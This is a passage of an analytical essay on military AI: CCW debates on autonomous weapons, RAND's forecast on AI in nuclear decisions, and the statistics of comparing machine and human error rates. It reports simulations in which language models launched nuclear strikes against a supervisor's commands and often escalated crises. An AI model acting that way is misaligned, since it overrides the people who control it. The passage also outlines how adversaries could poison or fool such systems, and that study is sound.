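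C-RAM also selects its own targets under an operator's supervision, and its task is even easier because few civilian objects fly like a mortar shell. The best example for the American argument was an underwater vessel armed with torpedoes, described in another presentation at the meetings. It would compare sonar readings with a register of ships and hold back or divert its torpedoes if it detected a civilian vessel. This would improve identification, but the system was still under development.

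### Replies at the 2018 meetings

The expert group met in April and August 2018. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, recorded that 84 states attended in April and that nearly all those that spoke wanted people to keep control over the use of force. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. She counted 26 states in favour of a ban, while France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any negotiation of new law. Speaking for the coalition, she called for a prohibition on weapons without an acceptable level of human control, a demand that a lower error rate would not meet (Wareham, 2018, *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*).

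The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records that some delegates asked about current error rates and whether existing technology can distinguish combatants from civilians. Two invited experts went further than the American paper. Mary Cummings of Duke University, a former US Navy fighter pilot, said that autonomous weapons would be far more discriminating than people if engineers solved the existing problems with computer perception. Viacheslav Pshikhopov, a Russian roboticist, cited an American example in which software identified moving objects with fewer errors than people did. He also said that human error causes 10 per cent of losses of unmanned systems, but that figure doesn't measure wrongful engagements.

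In August, Gautam Shroff, chief scientist at Tata Consultancy Services, warned that otherwise highly accurate deep learning systems (the kind of machine learning behind most image recognition) can make glaring errors with high confidence. He thought this showed why human judgment matters, but also that AI might help prevent war crimes.

The Red Cross objected partly on grounds unrelated to accuracy. Its 2018 ethics paper, excerpted by the Arms Control Association, raised three connected concerns: people would lose agency in decisions to use force, moral responsibility would become diffuse, and victims would lose dignity. The Red Cross thought these concerns might rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and could even limit those that target objects. The American paper does not answer them, because saving lives does not restore a human decision. But if the weapons did save many civilians,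 the Red Cross would have to explain why these concerns should outweigh those lives. At the August meeting, the Red Cross's chief legal officer, Knut Dörmann, added the practical problem that such weapons are hard to test because it is uncertain how they will behave.

Campaigners attacked the claim that automated weapons could have benefits. Human Rights Watch (2018) called it alarming that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States wanted to explore those benefits. Ray Acheson (2018) argued in *Effectuating our intention* that engineers cannot make software infallible, and suspected that the real motive was to kill remotely while keeping one's own troops safe. Acheson also reported the view of Elke Schwarz, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, that war is a human problem and that "tech-washing" it moves people further from responsibility for violence.

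Requiring automated weapons to be infallible is too strict, since soldiers make mistakes too. The objection about software is stronger as a doubt about testing, because good test results are a poor guide if nobody can predict when the software will fail. The suspicion about motives gives a reason to doubt that an army will spend as much on avoiding wrongful engagements as on protecting its troops. It does not refute the American argument, because a bomb that an army bought to protect its pilots can still spare civilians.

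The dispute continued into the drafting of the August conclusions. *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018) recounts that Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico repeatedly objected to any mention of "benefits". The group works by consensus, and the principle it agreed on avoids the word. Under it, states should consider using the technologies "in upholding compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law). American officials later cited this principle as reflecting their own view, although the group had agreed only that states should consider this use, not that it works.

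### How the argument developed in 2019 and 2020

The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) separates three uses of autonomy that the earlier paper had mixed together:

- A weapon finds a target that the operator has already chosen. For example, someone fires a missile at an anti-aircraft battery, and the missile recognises the battery by its radar emissions.
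- A machine advises the operator about what to attack. For example, a radar traces incoming shells back to the gun that fired them.
- A weapon selects targets that nobody knew about when the operator activated it. For example, a defensive system on a vehicle shoots down a rocket.

This largely corrects the weakness in the 2018 argument, because each use now needs its own evidence. American officials saw no new legal issue when an operator had already chosen the target and the autonomous function made the weapon more accurate. But they warned that a weapon designed for this use might cause unanticipated problems if an army let it select targets on its own. By that reasoning, the record of laser-guided bombs cannot show that a drone is fit to search for targets.

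The 2019 paper introduces a comparison with people when it discusses machine advice. According to the paper, an operator in combat could reasonably rely on the machine if its rate of false positives (civilian objects mistaken for military ones) was very low, even compared with a person's, and if other intelligence supported its assessment. The operator should seek more information if the rate was significant, the other evidence contradicted the machine and there was no hurry. The paper gives no threshold for "very low", and most real cases will fall between these two.

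The US government's boldest suggestion concerned weapons that select their own targets. A system that attacks enemy forces entering an area might be more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage, in which case the duty of precaution might call for using it. This comes close to claiming that the law can require automation. But the comparison is again with a crude weapon, since a mine cannot tell a tank from a school bus of similar weight. A soldier guarding the same area would be much harder to outperform.

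The officials also listed new benefits. Weapons could keep logs that help investigators, flag unusual uses for review (as banks flag suspicious payments) and record where unexploded munitions lie. Software updates could make a weapon better at avoiding civilians after an army has bought it, though a faulty update could make every weapon that received it worse.

The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) turned this analysis into draft conclusions for the expert group and repeated the list of five ways. It kept false positives as a factor in deciding whether to rely on a machine, but dropped the comparison with a person's rate. It also proposed that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or equipment malfunctions does not in itself violate the law. If states accepted this, a weapon could kill civilians by malfunctioning without anyone breaking the law, so legal compliance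 alone would not show that its error rate was acceptable.

The United States' statement *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (September 2020) repeats this case, saying that past practice demonstrates that autonomy can make weapons more precise and reduce the risk to civilians. US officials also asked the group to discuss real military applications and avoid "speculative scenarios". That preference may explain why they never forecast when machines would outperform soldiers, although in 2018 they had also pointed to "entirely new capabilities" that might spare civilians.

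It is unclear whether the US government still makes this argument in 2025–26. The administration has changed twice since the 2020 statement. In his September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems, Hegseth gives a different reason to move quickly, the risk of delay. This does not show that the government has abandoned the humanitarian case, since an order to commanders serves a different purpose from a paper for diplomats.

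## Geist and Lohn on nuclear decisions: an error-prone start, then fewer errors than humans

Unlike the American officials, Geist and Lohn (2018) made a forecast, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a paper published by the American research organisation RAND. They expected AI to make many errors when it first takes on a new military task and eventually to make fewer than people do, but they did not say when. Their forecast therefore supports both the case for automation and the worry about early deployment.

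The paper is about software that tracks an enemy's nuclear missiles or advises leaders in a crisis, not about battlefield robots. The relevant errors are false alarms, losing track of missiles and misreading intentions. Even if a system avoided these errors better than human advisers, that would not be evidence about whether a robot can distinguish a farmer from a gunman.

### The workshops and the three camps

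Edward Geist, a policy analyst, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer, drew on three RAND workshops in May and June 2017, where participants looked ahead to 2040. In Santa Monica, 16 people, many of them RAND researchers, worked through imagined conflicts, such as one where Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw. In San Francisco, 19 people, including prominent AI researchers, debated whether AI could find an enemy's missiles and whether it should advise leaders. In Arlington, Virginia, 15 people, including representatives of the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department, discussed what governments could do about the dangers.

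Geist and Lohn concentrated on AI that improves greatly but still makes mistakes, setting aside the possibilities that progress would stall or produce a superintelligence. They sorted opinions about such AI into three camps. Complacents thought that even advanced AI would change little, because nuclear war was too complicated and data about it too scarce. Alarmists thought that AI would endanger existing nuclear forces or fail the leaders who relied on it, and some would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. Subversionists thought that an enemy could trick it. Such trickery might help, because a country feels safer if it can hide its missiles from AI, or do harm, because a country may be readier to attack if it thinks it can hide the attack from AI.

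People in the same profession did not necessarily agree. At San Francisco, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could track enemy missiles. Another group, which included an expert on software that generates convincing fakes, replied that the missiles' owner could fool the tracker. Geist and Lohn also suspected that the AI engineers who attended cared more about safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have under-represented the complacent view. At most 50 people took part, and they could offer only opinions, since nobody had measured the error rates of either machines or people.

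### The break-in period

The forecast appears in a short passage headed "The Periods Beyond High Fallibility":

1. AI makes a new capability possible, such as tracking missile launchers or advising on escalation.
2. A "break-in period" follows, in which errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely.
3. The technology improves and the risks diminish.
4. Eventually the systems, though still fallible, become "less error-prone than their human alternatives" and so make the nuclear balance more stable.

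The workshop participants agreed that the time just after a new capability appears is the riskiest. Geist and Lohn do not say that the participants also agreed that AI would eventually make fewer errors than humans, so that may be their own conclusion.

The improvement depends on the main capabilities emerging in peacetime. If they do, Geist and Lohn write, it may be reasonable to expect progress to continue after governments could first field them. Engineers would then have time to make the systems more reliable, or users would at least learn the systems' limits. For example, an air force could run warning software alongside its human staff for ten years and compare their performance before any leader relied on the software. If war came in the third year, the air force would have to choose between an immature system and none.

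Even in peacetime, a government might field the system as soon as it could. The error-prone early period would then take place with real missiles, however much the software improved later. Geist and Lohn acknowledge this danger in their conclusions, mentioning possible pressure to use AI before it is mature.

Learning from mistakes is also unusually hard with nuclear weapons. Engineers can improve a car after it crashes, but one serious nuclear mistake could kill millions, so the software would have to improve through simulations, exercises and near misses. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, argue that AI combined with nuclear weapons is much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons are. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions.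 They also point out that conspicuous failures of early systems can make armies less enthusiastic, which might delay deployment until the technology is better.

In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (April 2018), Lohn and Geist were more guarded about advice to leaders. They wrote that machines may prove less error-prone than humans in many contexts, but that this was "still far off" for navigating conflicts. Their examples of impressive AI at the time were programs that played Go and poker, so their judgment is weak evidence about how far off it is now.

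### Tracking mobile missile launchers

Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first. It depends partly on each state's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. Russia and China rely heavily on missiles moved by road or rail, which are hard to destroy because they are hard to find. AI might threaten their ability to retaliate by combining data from many sensors to find the launchers.

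Even after a launcher is found, it can move while a weapon is on its way. If it can drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction, it could reach any point within 5 kilometres during a ten-minute missile flight, an area of about 79 square kilometres. During a three-minute flight, the area would be about 7 square kilometres. AI can help to find the launcher, and better guidance could help the weapon to follow it, but AI cannot shorten the flight.

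In earlier RAND modelling, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to cover one launcher from ten minutes away. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would reduce this to one or two. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might work. Geist and Lohn considered conventional weapons the more destabilising threat, because a country can threaten a conventional attack much more plausibly than a nuclear one.

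The tracking software could cause trouble long before it worked well. Geist and Lohn warn that AI may be destabilising because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty". The launchers' owner can ignore a tracker that obviously fails, but if it sometimes succeeds, the owner has to consider that it might find every launcher during the next crisis. The owner might then build more missiles, prepare to launch them at the first warning, or fire them before losing them. The attacker would also be in a hurry, because it might have only minutes to destroy the launchers.

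Russia may already have reacted to such a fear. According to Geist and Lohn, it once planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. It then invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, apparently in part because it worried that the United States could find the mobile missiles. Russia would probably have to launch the Sarmat while an attack was under way, which makes a false alarm more dangerous, whether or not the United States could really have found the mobile missiles.

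The forecast does not fit this case well. A tracker that made no errors would be worst for the launchers' owner, who could no longer count on retaliating. Geist and Lohn suggest a nearly effective capability might be even more dangerous than one that already works, but they also say an effective tracker could be destabilising, so fewer errors would not necessarily mean less risk. For tracking, Geist and Lohn put more hope in agreements not to base suitable weapons close to the launchers, and in the owner's ability to deceive the software.

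### AI as a trusted adviser

"Less error-prone" is a more natural goal for a decision-support system. Geist and Lohn thought it unlikely that the United States would let AI control launchers directly, but expected software to have a growing influence on the people who decide. They thought AI might play parts of military wargames better than any human by 2040, and that commanders would then probably treat its suggestions as at least as good as a human adviser's. But winning wargames only shows that the software is good at wargames, and Geist and Lohn called this trust "potentially unjustified".

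Developers have no real data for training a system to make nuclear decisions. They can collect thousands of photographs of tanks, but no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and there has never been a nuclear exchange. Simulations and exercises can help, though they include their designers' assumptions about how frightened leaders behave. Geist and Lohn note that the same lack of experience limits people. Nobody knows how often presidents and generals would misjudge a nuclear crisis, so the human baseline is uncertain too.

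The other difficulty is an enemy who wants the system to fail. A driver and a navigation app both want the car to arrive, but in a nuclear crisis one side may profit from the other's errors. Geist and Lohn describe three ways to cause them:

- hacking the system to alter the data that enter or leave it
- corrupting the training data, for instance by behaving in peacetime in ways that set a false precedent
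- manipulating what a trained system sees, for instance by choosing a pattern of launches that it will classify as safe

An enemy can sometimes manipulate a system's inputs without access to the system itself. An error rate from ordinary tests could therefore be far too low, because the enemy would look for the cases in which the software fails. Geist and Lohn want testers to simulate such attacks, but admit that nobody can imagine all of them. A state might even attack because it wrongly believed it could fool the other side's software.

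They also describe a very optimistic possibility, in which a government shares its advisory software with its rival. The rival could see which actions would lead the software to recommend escalation and would be less likely to take one by mistake. It could also deliberately take actions that fall just short of triggering that recommendation, or study the software for weaknesses.

### The 1983 false alarm

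In 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was responsible for alerting the Soviet leadership to an attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, recount that a siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". The system gave its report the "highest" confidence. Petrov had a "funny feeling" about it and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He told his superiors, correctly, that the system had malfunctioned.

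The system wrongly reported a launch, and did so with high confidence. Horowitz and colleagues also criticise the word "launch" on the screen, because the satellites had detected a flash and "launch" was an interpretation of it. The word "flash" would have made it clearer to Petrov what the system had and had not detected, although he would then have had to interpret the flash himself.

The incident is a good argument for having a person check the machine, but it is weak evidence that people are reliable, because one correct decision cannot show how often officers in Petrov's position would get it right. Petrov said he was close to guessing, and another officer with the same doubts might have passed on the alarm. If the missiles had been real, his decision would have delayed the warning of an attack.

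Geist and Lohn mention the incident as a reason to want better machines, since AI could make early warning more reliable. But attacks are so rare that even a very good system's alarms would mostly be false in quiet times. Suppose, with invented figures, that the daily chance of an attack is one in a million, and that a system detects every attack but raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days. Its false alarms would outnumber its real ones by 1,000 to 1. If AI prevented nine-tenths of the false alarms, the ratio would still be 100 to 1.

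In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 100 each day, the same improved system's real alarms would outnumber its false ones by 100 to 1. The likelihood that an alarm is real therefore depends heavily on the political situation, which a satellite cannot observe. Horowitz and colleagues think that people can use this context better than software that follows fixed rules, and that a machine-learning system could at best report that something unusual was happening.

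But people can also feed their misjudgments into a machine. During the Cold War, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a program called VRYAN to compare American and Soviet strength and notify leaders when they needed to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues explain that intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched the leaders' belief that the United States wanted to be able to win by striking first, and VRYAN's results reinforced that belief. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made a numerical answer seem more credible to them. In 1983 the Soviet Union allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. VRYAN is probably the closest historical precedent for Geist and Lohn's trusted adviser.

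### Which governments would automate first

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a government's willingness to take risks with automation depends on how secure it feels. A government that is confident it could retaliate gains little from automating more, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a surprise attack may think the risk worthwhile.

Their main example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that reportedly used light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Officers would activate it in a crisis. If it detected an explosion and could not reach the military leadership, it would wait a set time and then transfer launch authority to officers in a bunker. Accounts differ about how automatic it was. Former Soviet officers said its purpose was to reassure their own leaders, who would feel less need to launch on an ambiguous warning if retaliation was certain.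 If so, a risky form of automation might also have reduced the danger of a hasty human decision.

Insecurity also affects which errors a government tries hardest to avoid. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, and China is investing in AI partly to avoid that mistake. Since missing fewer attacks usually means raising more false alarms, two governments could disagree about whether a system makes fewer errors than people, even with the same test results.

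This is a problem for Geist and Lohn's peacetime condition. The governments most tempted to use an immature system are those that feel threatened even in peacetime, and better tracking of their missiles would make them feel more threatened. However, Horowitz and colleagues doubted in 2019 that cautious bureaucracies would be among the first to use machine learning in nuclear operations. People sometimes distrust machines that outperform them, and sometimes trust them too much (*How partial safety gains could lead to deployment too early* describes how one can turn into the other). Horowitz and colleagues also thought well-designed automation could reduce false alarms and give leaders more time to decide.

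### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, are now something like the adviser that the workshops imagined, and researchers have begun to test how they behave in imaginary nuclear crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

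Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in 95 per cent of the games, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). The models used nuclear weapons less often. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, or went further in 64 per cent of its games, compared with 79 per cent for Gemini and 86 per cent for Claude. The games reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

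GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A government that had tested it only in games without a deadline would have badly underestimated the danger. Payne could not completely separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline.

The study covered only 21 games, and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that it had not been peer-reviewed. The simulation also gave the leaders personalities, including an unpredictable one, and every game had a winner, which may have encouraged aggression. No people played the same games for comparison. The models were also playing leaders, a job nobody proposes to give them. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said,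 according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already advise human strategists.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing models as advisers. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models recommended what a particular country should do. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The share of answers that recommended either threatening or using them ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both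 Chinese models.

The models often contradicted themselves. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. The researchers had no list of correct answers, but a nuclear threat can't be both good and bad advice in the same situation, so at least some of the contradictory answers must have been poor advice. Consistency doesn't guarantee good advice either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

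The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear strategies and some of the differences in recommendations may be appropriate. They also warn that multiple-choice questions leave out important options, such as conditional negotiation or asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time.

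More capable models may not be safer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which 12 models showed catastrophic behaviour, including launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. General progress in AI may therefore not end the early, error-prone period, though a simulation cannot show how often a real system would disobey.

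Few studies compare the models with people. Jensen and colleagues cite a wargame by Lamparth and colleagues about a conflict between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in that game, but it had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues did not put their own scenarios to people, partly because experts can disagree so sharply that a fair comparison would need answers from many of them.

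## What "less error-prone than humans" means and how it could be shown

Geist and Lohn's forecast that AI will become less error-prone than people has no definite meaning until someone specifies the task, the conditions, the kind of error and the human baseline. The same is true of Arkin's hopes for robots. A targeting system might make fewer mistakes than tired conscripts when identifying tanks in a desert, but more than an experienced crew when identifying them in a town. Two generals with good data could then disagree about whether the system is less error-prone than humans.

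Self-driving cars are a useful civilian parallel because they have a large public record. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports that the American company's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The company says they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles and found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

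### Task, conditions, kind of error and baseline

Even this record supports a narrower claim than "driverless taxis are safer than people". The company's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little, and its cities get hardly any snow. At junctions, the cars had 12 crashes in which an airbag went off, compared with about 241 expected for human drivers. They had 9 head-on crashes of this severity compared with an expected 13, a difference that could be due to chance. IIHS found that the cars' crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. An army would also have to claim an advantage at a specific task in specific conditions, such as recognising armoured vehicles from the air, by day, in open country.

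The result also depends on which errors people count. *Rise of the machines*, the research paper behind the IIHS figures, reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. With weapons, the two main kinds of error are wrongful engagements and missed targets, and a machine can make fewer errors of one kind than soldiers do and more of the other. Wrongful engagements also differ in severity, since the weapon may hit an empty lorry or a full bus.

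A rate needs something to divide by, too. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. If a researcher used the first figure for people and then recorded a driverless car as crashing once in 100 miles, the car would look twice as dangerous although it had done no worse. An army could make the same mistake by comparing a machine's errors per object examined with soldiers' errors per attack. (A lower rate per attack can also go with more wrongful attacks in total, if the army attacks more often. *How partial safety gains could lead to deployment too early* deals with this.)

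The human baseline could be soldiers working alone or soldiers aided by software. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers working alone attack the wrong target 8 times in 100, an autonomous weapon does so 5 times, and soldiers aided by the weapon's recognition software do so 3 times. The weapon would then reduce errors only if soldiers would otherwise work without the software. But software does not always reduce errors when people use it as an aid. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes that people who supervise partly automated cars can lose attention, and that many trust the system too much. Testers therefore have to measure how soldiers and the software perform together.

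Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a similar objection to Waymo's baseline. Critics say that average drivers include distracted people and people in old cars, so the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly answers this. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models. The choice of baseline made little difference there, but it could make a large difference for weapons, because a thermal sight or a targeting aid may greatly change a soldier's error rate.

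### Rare targets

Suppose a drone's software examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. It finds 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. It flags 19 real targets and about 20 of the other 980 objects, so roughly half of its flags are wrong. A person may catch some of these mistakes if the software only advises, but an autonomous weapon that attacks whatever the software flags would attack about 20 objects that are not lawful targets.

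A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that its software finds 95 per cent of targets, correctly ignores 98 per cent of other objects, and classifies 97.9 per cent of all objects correctly. The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only 2 per cent of the objects are targets, so software that never flagged anything would classify 98 per cent correctly.

The table compares this software with a hypothetical soldier who finds 80 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects. The second area has ten times as many targets as the first.

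| Among 1,000 objects | Missed targets | Wrong flags | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 targets: machine | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 20 targets: soldier | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 200 targets: machine | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| 200 targets: soldier | 40 | 8 | 48 |

The machine makes more errors than the soldier where targets are rare and fewer where they are common, although neither has changed. An army therefore can't apply the result of an exercise full of enemy tanks to a patrol that will meet hardly any. The total also combines errors that people weigh differently. Someone concerned mainly with civilians would prefer the soldier, who makes fewer wrong flags in both areas, while a commander facing 200 tanks might care more about the 30 extra that the soldier misses.

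### Faults that every copy shares

A correlated failure is the same fault appearing at once in many systems that share software or data. If 1,000 soldiers each make one decision, with an independent 1 per cent chance of error, they will make about 10 errors, and very rarely more than 20. If 1,000 weapons with identical software make those decisions instead, with a 0.5 per cent chance of all failing together and no other errors, they will average 5 errors, half as many as the soldiers. But they will make no errors in 199 cases out of 200, and 1,000 errors in the remaining case.

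Someone who cares only about the expected number of errors should choose the weapons, but there are good reasons to care about the worst case too. A thousand wrongful attacks in one hour could overwhelm hospitals or start a war, while the same number spread over many years might not. Commanders might also have no time within that hour to notice the fault and stop the rest of the fleet.

Soldiers' errors are not fully independent either. A false intelligence report can mislead a whole battalion, and a fair comparison would include such cases. An army can also reduce the risk of all its weapons failing together by using more than one program. If half the weapons ran separately developed software with the same 0.5 per cent chance of failure, the average number of errors would still be 5, but a failure would usually cause 500 errors instead of 1,000. Failures would, however, happen about twice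 as often. The two programs would also have to fail for different reasons, which is doubtful if both developers trained them on the same photographs.

Shared faults make test results look better than they are. Testing 1,000 identical weapons on one morning is closer to running one trial than 1,000, because if one copy of the software can cope with that morning's light and terrain, the others probably can too.

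### How many trials a proof needs

If a weapon's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. When n is large, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

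In the RAND study *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that their death rate was no higher than this, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

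Showing that a machine is *better* than people takes much longer, because testers have to tell two rates apart. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a))²

where h is the human failure rate and a is the machine's. The 1.645 holds the risk of declaring the machine better when it is not to 5 per cent, and the 0.842 holds the risk of overlooking a real improvement to 20 per cent. If the cars' death rate were 20 per cent lower than human drivers', testers would need about 11 billion miles to show it, or roughly 500 years with the same hundred cars. If it were 5 per cent lower, they would need 215 billion.

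Weapons would need fewer trials if soldiers make wrongful engagements much more often than drivers kill people. With an invented human error rate of 1 in 100, the formula gives about 4,800 trials for a machine that is 30 per cent better than people, 12,400 for one 20 per cent better and 235,000 for one 5 per cent better. The number grows without limit as the machine's rate approaches the human rate. This is a problem for Riesen's standard that a weapon should match people, because no number of trials can show that two rates are exactly equal. Testers could instead show that the machine is at most a stated margin worse than people, an approach that Kalra and Paddock also mention.

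Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles, but that is still too few to detect a difference in fatal crashes alone, because the RAND figure was a minimum that assumed no deaths. Waymo collected these miles without a human driver in the car, after deciding the cars were safe enough. That fits Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test-driving cannot establish such low death rates before release. An army would gather the equivalent evidence by using the weapon in war, where the failures would be wrongful engagements, many of which investigators might never discover.

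These calculations assume that a tester knows nothing about a machine except its record. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the record adds to existing confidence, since vehicle developers always take many precautions. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a weapon fails once in 100,000 attempts, but see a 10 per cent chance that a hidden fault makes it fail once in 1,000. After 3,000 clean trials, the probability of the hidden fault falls to about 0.6 per cent. From the record alone, a tester could conclude only that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 1,000. Prior knowledge therefore greatly reduces the testing needed, but the conclusion depends heavily on the initial 90 per cent, which may come from the company selling the weapon.

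A large set of trials can also include only a few in the conditions that matter. If 29,700 of the 30,000 failure-free trials took place in open country and 300 in towns, the 3/n rule shows only that the failure rate in towns is below about 1 in 100.

### Changed conditions, deception and updates

Each of these figures assumes that the trials resemble the weapon's actual use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that test data must be complete and representative of the target environment. Developers can fall short of this as soon as they divide their data. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common practice of splitting one collection of data at random, training the software on one part and testing it on the other. The test pictures then come from the same places, seasons and cameras as the training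 pictures, so a good score is little evidence of how the software will perform elsewhere.

Repeated adjustment can add to the problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. If developers keep tuning it to do well there, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training included them. Conditions also change during a war. Colijn and Podar mention new uniforms, which can confuse software that learned to recognise combatants by the old ones. An army that runs out of military lorries may also start using civilian pickup trucks, which would make the software's definition of a military vehicle out of date.

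An enemy will also look for the cases in which the software fails, as with the nuclear systems that Geist and Lohn studied. A weapon that misidentifies one vehicle in 50,000, always because of an unusual pattern of shadow on the roof, could easily get through 30,000 trials without a failure. An enemy who painted that pattern on its tanks could make the weapon fail to recognize nearly all of them, even though the test result was accurate for the vehicles tested. A more ruthless enemy might try to make buses resemble military vehicles, so that attacks on them would discredit the army that carried them out.

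Camouflage and decoys also fool soldiers, so people would not necessarily handle deception better than automated weapons. But an enemy who captures one drone can experiment on it in private until a trick works, and that trick will probably work on every drone with the same software. Simulated attacks before deployment would expose only some of these tricks.

After a software update, the version in use is no longer the one that passed the tests, so on a strict view the count of clean trials goes back to zero. Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its releases, because smaller groups would give less certain results. It also evaluates each new release separately before using it. Pooling is reasonable for judging the cars' overall effect so far, but it could hide a recent release that was worse than the earlier ones. An army could rerun its old tests on every new version, as long as developers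 did not tune the software to those tests.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* explains that when a test reveals an error, engineers cannot remove just that error by adjusting the network's parameters, because they do not know where in the network it arose. They can retrain the network with more examples, but this may change its behaviour in cases it used to get right.

Some newer systems change even without a software update. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched one such project, Agent Network, to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options. An agent that remembers its earlier work changes from one week to the next, so test results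 can go out of date. Each step also supplies the input for the next, which makes variation between runs harder to interpret than variation in single answers.

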